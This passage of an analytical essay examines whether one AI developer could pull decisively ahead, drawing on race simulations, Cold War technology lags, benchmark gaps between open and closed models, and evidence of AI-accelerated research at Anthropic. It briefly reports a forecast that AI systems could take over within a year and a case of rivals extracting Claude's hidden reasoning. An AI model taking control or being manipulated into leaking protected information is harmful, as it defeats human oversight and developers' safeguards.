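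Sytsma gives two explanations for why so few runs are driven by technology and use alone. The better one seems to be that wider use of AI soon runs into a shortage of hardware, after which the loop depends on investment. The other is that these runs require narrow conditions, but most draws with a negative *λ*₁ satisfy the condition for this loop. This is because *β* and *ρ* each range from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ cannot exceed 0.11 when both are negative.

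A self-reinforcing lead can be very small. The runs in the middle row of the table ended after 20 years with an average income ratio of only 1.3. A country 30 per cent richer than its rival is hardly dominant, although the same feedback might take it much further in time. Sytsma also notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit.

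The model compares income per person, so a 100-fold gap is not quite the same as outgrowing the world. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people would produce about 81 per cent of world output if its income per person were 100 times everyone else's, and 5 per cent if it were 1.3 times. The model also has no trade between the two sides and no third countries, so it cannot be used to test Davidson's first objection, that the others could form a larger bloc.

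### When the follower tries to slow the leader

Sytsma repeated the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, this time with the follower trying to slow the leader once the income gap reached 5-fold. In the broader of two policies, "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to turn income into hardware. In the other, "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

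| Strongest version of the policy | 100-fold gap prevented when AI progress feeds itself | 100-fold gap prevented otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-stack denial** | 12% | 93% |
| **Ecosystem containment** | 1% | 19% |

In the runs with self-reinforcing progress, when strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Starting denial earlier helped, but still prevented only about a quarter of these gaps. Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts, because the longer it waits, the larger the gap the feedback builds on.

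The low figure of 12 per cent depends heavily on how much the strongest policy lowers *λ*₁. That policy, strong denial, lowers it by 0.06, which can make it negative only in runs where it began between 0 and 0.06, or 12 per cent of the positive range. A policy that lowered *λ*₁ by 0.30 would cover 60 per cent of the range and should prevent far more of these gaps, though the model can't show whether any follower could carry out such a policy.

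## How large leads have been, from the atomic bomb to today's AI developers

The length of the leader's head start hardly affected whether gaps closed in Sytsma's simulations, but it determines the outcome in Bostrom's example of a twelve-month takeoff. Bostrom uses a lead of six months, and with any lead over three months, the follower would not have reached the crossover by the time the leader finishes. It therefore matters whether leads that long are common.

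### Six Cold War races

Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important for military or symbolic reasons, and estimated very roughly how long the second power took to follow the first.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission bomb** | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| **Fusion bomb** | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
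| **Satellite launch** | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| **Human spaceflight** | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| **Intercontinental missile** | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| **Missile with several independently aimed warheads** | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Three of the six lags are four months or less and the other three are at least three years, so the table doesn't show that a six-month lead is typical. But five of the six are longer than the three months that matter in Bostrom's scenario.

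The lags depend on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet fusion test of 1953 came nine months after the American one. The figure of 36 months fits the test of November 1955, the first Soviet test to use a two-stage design like the American bomb's. In spaceflight, an American flew a month after Yuri Gagarin, but the flight lasted fifteen minutes and did not reach orbit. No American orbited the Earth until ten months after Gagarin did.

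The table covers six technologies that both powers eventually acquired, so it leaves out races that only one of them finished. For example, the Soviet Union never landed a crew on the Moon, a feat with at least as much symbolic value as launching a satellite. Other countries also took much longer to catch up. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, and China first sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. Neither superpower led in everything, and no lead let one dominate the other, even during the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

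Leads used to last far longer. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after Chinese potters did. Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten leads further without eliminating them.

### From bombs to software

Construction time accounted for much of the Soviet lag in fission bombs. Spies had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviets did not start up their first reactor for making plutonium in quantity until 1948. By contrast, someone who obtains a finished AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model immediately on suitable chips.

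Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison, because they need no new factories. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered two of its most important methods in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers in the British government's communications security group had known them since the early 1970s, but the government did not reveal this until 1997, so outsiders could not have measured the lead while it lasted. The lead also seems to have done Britain little good, since the group made little use of the discovery.

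AI development resembles both cases. Training a leading model requires data centres that cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so a shortage of chips can hold a follower back much as a shortage of plutonium did. But a better training method can be kept secret, as the British cryptography was. The historical cases support Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years, but they can't show where in that range an AI developer's lead would fall.

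He also warned that lags between software projects are hard to measure, because developers release programs in small steps and competing products do different things. AI models are somewhat easier to compare, since researchers can give them all the same tests.

### The leading companies

Epoch AI and the research firm Artificial Analysis each publish an index that combines many such tests into one score. Epoch AI's is called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

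In autumn 2026 the software developer Simon Willison reported the Artificial Analysis index scores at the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Kimi with 55, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 all had 53. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had listed OpenAI's best model at 60 and Google's and Anthropic's at 57. The autumn scores are lower because the index had changed its tests, so only scores from the same version are comparable.

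To measure how far behind a company is in months rather than points, one can find the first date on which any rival scored at least as high as the company's model. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, scored 156.2, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 156.6 eight weeks earlier. Meta's April model was about nine weeks behind the first models to reach its level. The leading American companies were therefore roughly two months apart, and the lead was changing hands, with OpenAI taking first place from Google in March.

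The lead used to be more stable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, stayed at the top of the index longer than any other model.

If the follower in Bostrom's scenario lagged by two months, it would pass the crossover a month before the leader finished. That would be a much closer race than he describes, provided that public scores reflect what the companies can do.

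### Open models against closed ones

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. People therefore often use how far open models lag behind closed ones as a rough guide to how far China lags behind the United States.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days before an open model's weights became public a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The scores come from a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. After the release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any single figure depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and, with no better open model released since, 93 days behind by 3 December.

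The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. It trailed the best Chinese open model by almost three months, so country of origin alone doesn't explain a model's lag.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from January to May 2026. Its rule is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of repeated resamples of the test results. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

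Open models are further behind in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The score comes from a specialised version of Epoch's index. When Epoch AI introduced this version in June, it combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

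Governments also measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a four-month-old American model in cybersecurity but only a six-month-old one overall. Open models are therefore not always furthest behind in cybersecurity.

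Forecasts of this lag can soon look too long. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models comparable to the company's Claude Mythos Preview had arrived. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish. GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability but may not be as good, so the report is compatible with Epoch's longer estimate.

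### American and Chinese developers

In a much-quoted comparison, Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464.

The 2.7 per cent gap means very little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference in points matters. The American model's 39-point lead means that people prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change that rate, but it would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent.

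The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contrasts the 2.7 per cent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those earlier figures appear to come from ordinary tests marked out of 100. If so, comparing them with the 2.7 per cent can't show how much the gap has shrunk. Arena also measures which answers people like, and users can like two models equally even when only one could carry out a long research project.

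Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models is more useful here. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of fourteen. Every model at the frontier of its index in that period was American. The average lag is longer than the one for open models partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best early open models.

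### Whether the lags are shrinking

In June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to open-source models' shrinking lag on the main Artificial Analysis index (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). The line reached zero on 3 December, but Dborin didn't trust it because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka published his figure of 93 days on 3 December.

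*How far behind is open-source AI?*, another series using the main index, also shows a large fall. Other measures show a smaller fall or none.

| Measure of the open–closed lag | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ***How far behind is open-source AI?*** | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 3.4 months, mid-2026 |
| **Raschka, lag at release** | 71 days, July 2024; 130 days, January 2025 | 95 days, July 2026; 64 days, November 2026 |
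| **Epoch AI, general index** | 3 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 |
| **Dborin, average of 18 tests** | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months |
| **AISI, cybersecurity** | 6 to 10 months, most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months, mid-2026 |

A trend that starts in December 2024 looks very different from one that starts in January 2025. The 9.8-month lag, the widest in its series, belongs to a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, and *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 tests, puts the smallest gap on record at about that time.

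The evidence for a shrinking lag is strongest in cybersecurity, where AISI ran similar tests in both years. In general ability, the lag has risen and fallen without a clear trend, and the best open models have stayed a few months behind for about three years.

### What scores hide and exaggerate

A test stops separating models once they all get nearly everything right, so an old test can hide a large gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore divides recent history into eras and uses different tests for each. New tests can also be misleading if their questions are public, because developers can tune their models to those questions. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI also thinks such tuning makes its own figure too low.

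An average lag can also hide differences between tasks. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model four months older. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It kept pace with the same older model for eleven steps, then stalled at about the level of a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. But a takeoff would depend on AI carrying out long research projects, so a lag on long tasks probably matters more than a lag on short ones.

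Public scores also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software. If a closed developer uses each new model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open developer does so for one month, the true lag is two months longer than the gap between release dates. Comparing public scores would have missed the British cryptographers' lead, and it would also miss the early part of a takeoff inside a company that had stopped releasing its best systems.

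Some errors make followers look further behind than they are. Claude Opus 4.7 counts as eight weeks behind Gemini 3.1 Pro because it scored half a point less, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own service before its weights were public, so counting from the weights' release overstates its lag. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A follower could use the savings to run more copies, an advantage not reflected in the scores.

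The true lag between the best American and Chinese systems is probably longer than two or three months, the low end of these estimates. Unreleased models and private tests suggest this, and half-point differences and late weight releases seem unlikely to offset that evidence. The gap between the leading American companies is harder to judge because each has unreleased models.

### A constant lag when progress speeds up

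Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts a lag into a difference in ability. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The ratio between them is therefore

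2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

So when the best closed model can handle tasks of twelve hours, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven.

If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to 21. When the closed model could handle twelve-hour tasks, the open one would be limited to tasks of about 35 minutes. To keep the ratio at 1.74, the open developers would have to cut their lag to 24 days. Past measurements don't show whether they could, because those measurements come from a period when followers had months to respond to each advance.

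Mozilla's figures also include a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This is the same kind of extrapolation as the one that put the lag at zero on 3 December, and it is about as reliable.

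## Whether automated AI research is speeding up the leader

A lag of a few months becomes a wide gap in capability only if progress accelerates and one project starts accelerating well before the others. Both conditions now depend largely on AI systems that do AI research. There is fairly good evidence that such systems have sped up progress at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that any company is the only one getting this speedup.

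### When the feedback accelerates

Better AI speeds up research on software (here, everything except the chips, including algorithms and training data), but new ideas also become harder to find.

The balance between these effects depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, meaning each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency. This is Cunningham and colleagues' threshold restated in terms of effort.

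Suppose a company has accumulated 100 units of research effort and its AI systems add 100 more a year, a rate that doubles each time the software becomes twice as efficient.

| *r* | First doubling of efficiency | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| **1** | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| **2** | 5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |

When *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much new effort as the last, but the company has twice the research labour to supply it.

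### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts numbers on this loop. It starts when a company fully automates its AI research, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays fixed, which is a cautious assumption because companies would probably keep buying chips. From that point,

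next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

where *p* measures how much extra labour helps. At its median value of 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress only about 23 per cent faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial speed-up of software progress** | 2 | 8 | 32 |
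| ***r*** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| ***p*** | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent rate** | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The company made at least three years of progress within one year in about 60 per cent of runs, and at least ten years of progress in about 20 per cent. For the same progress within four months, the figures were about 40 and 10 per cent. These are years of total AI progress. Half of that progress has recently come from additional computing power, so three years of it would require six years' worth of software progress.

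Forethought reached its median *r* of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. It doubled that estimate because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's main training. It then reduced the figure to account for the fixed supply of computing power, the lack of ever-larger machines on which to try new methods, and ideas becoming harder to find. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, the median would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

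For a race, however, the initial speed-up may matter more than *r*. At the median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. Acceleration then stops about a sixth of the way to the limits of software, after nearly two years' worth of progress. Most of the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. If a follower automated its research six months after the leader, the leader would in those six months make as much software progress as it would have made in four years at the old pace, while the follower would make only six months' worth. A leader could therefore pull ahead even with *r* slightly below 1, if the follower took long enough to automate its own research.

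In practice, the jump would be less sudden because weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and found some of the easier improvements, probably at several companies. Forethought also ran a version with a gradual build-up and reached similar overall conclusions, but it has little confidence in the specific numbers.

### What history cannot settle

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives only its author's views, explains why *r* is hard to estimate. Researchers usually infer past software progress from the computing power, test scores and release dates of existing models, but companies often keep the computing power secret, and few tests stay useful for long. Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves therefore run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

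Some estimates of *r* assumed only threefold progress a year, so a tenfold rate would raise them considerably. But the same essay gives a reason to lower them. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about 30 times larger. If many improvements work like this, some of the progress that studies attribute to research effort came from larger training runs. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would therefore achieve less than we would expect from past progress.

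The author thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before studying the evidence, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year at about 15 per cent. He wants larger-scale experiments and tests of how a shortage of computing power affects researchers' progress. Until someone runs them, it seems premature to be confident that *r* is above or below 1.

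### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

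The main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Unreleased models also make a difference, because someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and then returned to its old pace, as Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

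METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

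If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. A simple version of the calculation assumes that software and training compute once contributed equally to progress, and that only software has sped up:

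(3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2

So software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, tripling its output with no extra computing power takes nine times the labour (3²). Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

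That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had earlier criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that staff estimated in the spring that AI made them about four times as productive, while an outside researcher estimated 1.6 times. A 1.6-fold gain in labour would have made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Either AI became far more useful to researchers between spring and autumn, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

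Anthropic was also well short of the full automation that Forethought simulated. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". A doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is above 1 either, because partial automation could raise the pace once and leave it there. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. METR could be right about the current pace even if, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

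### Forecasts after the assessment

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

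Not all of these forecasts require further acceleration. One of the simple extrapolations would put the superhuman researcher before the end of 2027 even if progress only continued at its recent pace. The full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

METR's findings were the largest single reason the forecasts changed, so the forecasts do not independently confirm those findings. Several of the extrapolations also use Anthropic's figures for its own staff and research, so an error in those figures would affect most of the methods at once.

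According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, who had long defended a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. His warning is about people losing control of AI, which could happen even if several companies had similar capabilities.

### One developer or several

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, warns that such an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. It also contains evidence that more than one company is automating its research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August under high-level human supervision, up from about 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks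 that would take its staff days.

Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models. It also measures how much of the work AI leads, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26 per cent is mostly tasks that were never delaying the research, automating them might barely affect the pace. OpenAI's statement gives no comparable percentage, so we can't tell from the two which company is further along.

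Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

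The October report is better evidence about pace because, unlike the interview, it describes a measurement. Still, AI may have begun to matter more at Google in the weeks between the two, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helped without changing the trend. Either way, a head start for Anthropic might not last long.

Public scores also make it unlikely that Anthropic started level with its rivals and was the only one to speed up over the past year. If it had moved at 1.9 times its old pace from October 2025, by May 2026 it would have gained about six months on a rival still moving at that old pace. But the leading American companies were only about two months apart in May. The others may have sped up too, or Anthropic may have started behind. Its unreleased models may also have been further ahead than its public ones.

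Todd had already suggested that Anthropic might just have been catching up. It had trailed on Epoch AI's index, so it could improve faster than its rivals without overtaking them. METR's analysis is consistent with this. When it included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic might tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

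### Who has the chips

Once AI does the research, a developer's chip supply determines both how many automated researchers it can run and how many experiments they can perform. A company that trails today because its staff are weaker might then gain more from its data centres than it loses from its staff, and with enough chips it could improve faster than the leader.

Forethought's equations give a rough estimate of how much extra computing power might speed up a developer's research. With the median values, a developer with *m* times the research computing power of another at the same level improves its software *m*^0.6 times as fast. Twice the computing power makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and four times makes it about 2.3 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the increase in computing power because larger research efforts duplicate more work.

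The table shows how long a better-supplied follower would take to catch up, counting from the month the leader fully automates its research. The figures are calculated from Forethought's equations and do not appear in its paper.

| Follower's research computing power, relative to the leader's | If it automates 2 months later | If it automates 6 months later |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | Does not draw level | Does not draw level |
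| **Twice as much** | After 5.9 months | After 17.6 months |
| **Four times as much** | After 3.5 months | After 10.6 months |
| **Ten times as much** | After 2.7 months | After 8 months |

If the leader needed only twelve months to reach strong superintelligence, a follower six months behind would need a little over three times the leader's computing power to get there at the same time. A follower two months behind would need only about one-third more. Extra chips can therefore make up for a short delay fairly easily, but making up for a long delay in a short takeoff takes a very large advantage in computing power.

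The calculation assumes that the follower copies nothing and that neither side gets more chips. A leader with better AI might earn more and buy more computing power, which would make it harder to overtake. But the table compares only software. A follower with more chips can also train larger models, so it could match the leader's overall capability before its software catches up. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that many improvements work better at larger scales, in which case the follower might also get more out of the same ideas.

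A company's total number of chips is only a rough guide to how much AI research it can do, because it also needs chips to serve customers. If the leader uses half of its chips for research and a follower with twice as many uses a quarter, they have the same amount of computing power for research. How a company divides that computing power between running AI researchers and running their experiments also matters. If labour and experiments are equally important, as Forethought assumes, an even split is best. A company that used 90 per cent for AI researchers and 10 per cent for experiments would get only 60 per cent as much research input as it would from an even split.

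Outsiders know little about how AI developers allocate computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment. Even a completed check would have covered only one company. Public information is therefore not enough to establish which developer could run the largest automated research effort, or whether that developer also has the best model.

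### How to recognise a project accelerating alone

If a leader's own AI is driving its acceleration, its followers should speed up only months later, when their own AI is as capable. Several companies speeding up in the same month would point to a shared cause.

To see this pattern, evaluators would need to run the same tests on every leading developer's best internal models and record when the developer's own researchers first had access to each model, rather than when it was released. The pace would also have to keep rising, because a single jump to a faster pace is not self-sustaining acceleration.

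Evaluators would also need to know what caused any speedup. A company could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams with its newest AI and teams with last year's, give them the same computing power, and measure what they achieve. This would be better than asking staff how much faster they feel. Repeating the trial with different amounts of computing power would help show how much a shortage of chips limits automated research.

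Some of the signs Todd recommends watching are less useful for judging whether automated research is speeding up the leader. He noted in spring that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30 per cent in four months, and that revenue at leading AI companies was growing faster than before. Rising chip prices may show that AI labour is becoming more valuable across the industry, but they don't show whose research is accelerating. One company's revenue could also grow faster because it was taking customers from another.

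GovAI wants governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require those companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast their AI is improving and how they allocate research spending. Comparable reports from all of them would help most, and the wording would matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic stated publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

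Such reports would also have to come quickly. Under Forethought's median assumptions, a company that had just automated its research would progress about four times as fast as developers have in recent years. If an assessment took eleven weeks, as METR's at Anthropic did, the company would meanwhile make as much progress as developers have recently made in about ten months.

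## Whether followers can copy what the leader has

A company that automates its research months before anyone else keeps that advantage only while its rivals lack the results. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leading cyclist while those behind ride in shelter. A technological leader likewise puts effort into discoveries that followers can copy with much less. But a follower who falls too far behind may no longer be able to use what the leader produces, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter.

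### When copying gets harder as the gap grows

Bostrom gives several reasons why followers might not be able to copy the leader. A follower may not understand the leader's advances, or the leader may have moved to a new technical platform, so that its improvements don't work on older systems. A leader that is far enough ahead may also be able to stop leaks or sabotage its rivals.

In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a wider gap always means more copying. If copying instead stops when the gap gets too wide, a brief acceleration could have a permanent effect. As an invented example, suppose the leader's faster research adds 2 points to the gap each month and copying removes a tenth of the gap. The gap then settles at 20 points. Now suppose followers can copy nothing once they are more than 30 points behind. A gap of 20 is still stable, but if a short burst of progress takes the leader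 35 points ahead, copying stops and the gap keeps growing by 2 points a month after the burst ends.

Nobody knows where this limit lies for AI. Today's followers seem to be well within it, since they trail by months and use the same basic model designs as the leaders. Some kinds of copying also require very little understanding. A thief can run a stolen model, for example, without knowing how its makers trained it.

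Bostrom also expects an AI system to leak less than a human organisation. Employees have their own interests, so a rival can hire them away or bribe them. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, in which case a rival would have no disgruntled insider to recruit. But an AI with no motive to leak can still be tricked into revealing information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how several Chinese companies got its model Claude to write out reasoning that Anthropic wanted to keep hidden. Theft is also more damaging when the researchers are AIs, because a thief who copies one can run thousands of copies.

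### Ideas, people and finished models

Followers can get ideas from published research, but they still have to build the system themselves. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite this among several examples of how quickly AI knowledge spreads. They think that when a leader speeds up, its competitors often do too as a result.

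A product can also reveal an idea even if its developer doesn't publish the method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, but revealed little about how it had built the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think o1 helped OpenAI's competitors mainly by proving that the approach worked, so they knew where to direct their effort.

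DeepSeek may also have copied more directly. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) list twelve American models whose outputs they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and another model, V3. But at least eight of these came out after R1's first release, and o1 is not on the list. The list is therefore weak evidence that copying explains the original R1, though the agencies may be right about later versions.

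People who change jobs can teach their new employer how to build the next model, including much that never appears in papers. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom calls the movement of staff and interns an important way for ideas to spread. In summer 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. By the following April, Meta had a model only about nine weeks behind the first to reach the same level. The new staff probably helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, so it is unclear from this case how much they contributed.

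When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone gets the finished model that day. DeepSeek, for example, built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models. The weights don't include the training data or methods, so recipients can adapt the model more easily than they can repeat its training. The most advanced developers mostly keep their weights private, so open releases mainly spread capabilities that followers already have.

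A follower that copies some of the leader's abilities can pass them on to many others. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a route from American closed models, through alleged unauthorised copying, to Chinese open models and then back to Western developers. The American company Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from the Chinese model Kimi when it made its own model, Inkling, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of their models' outputs.

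Followers can steal weights, code or plans. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company, and they think others may have gone undetected. In a more detailed example from Anthropic, suspected Russian spies stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Within several days they had worked out its design, parts and suppliers, and learned about an unannounced product. A thief with suitable chips could use stolen model weights even sooner.

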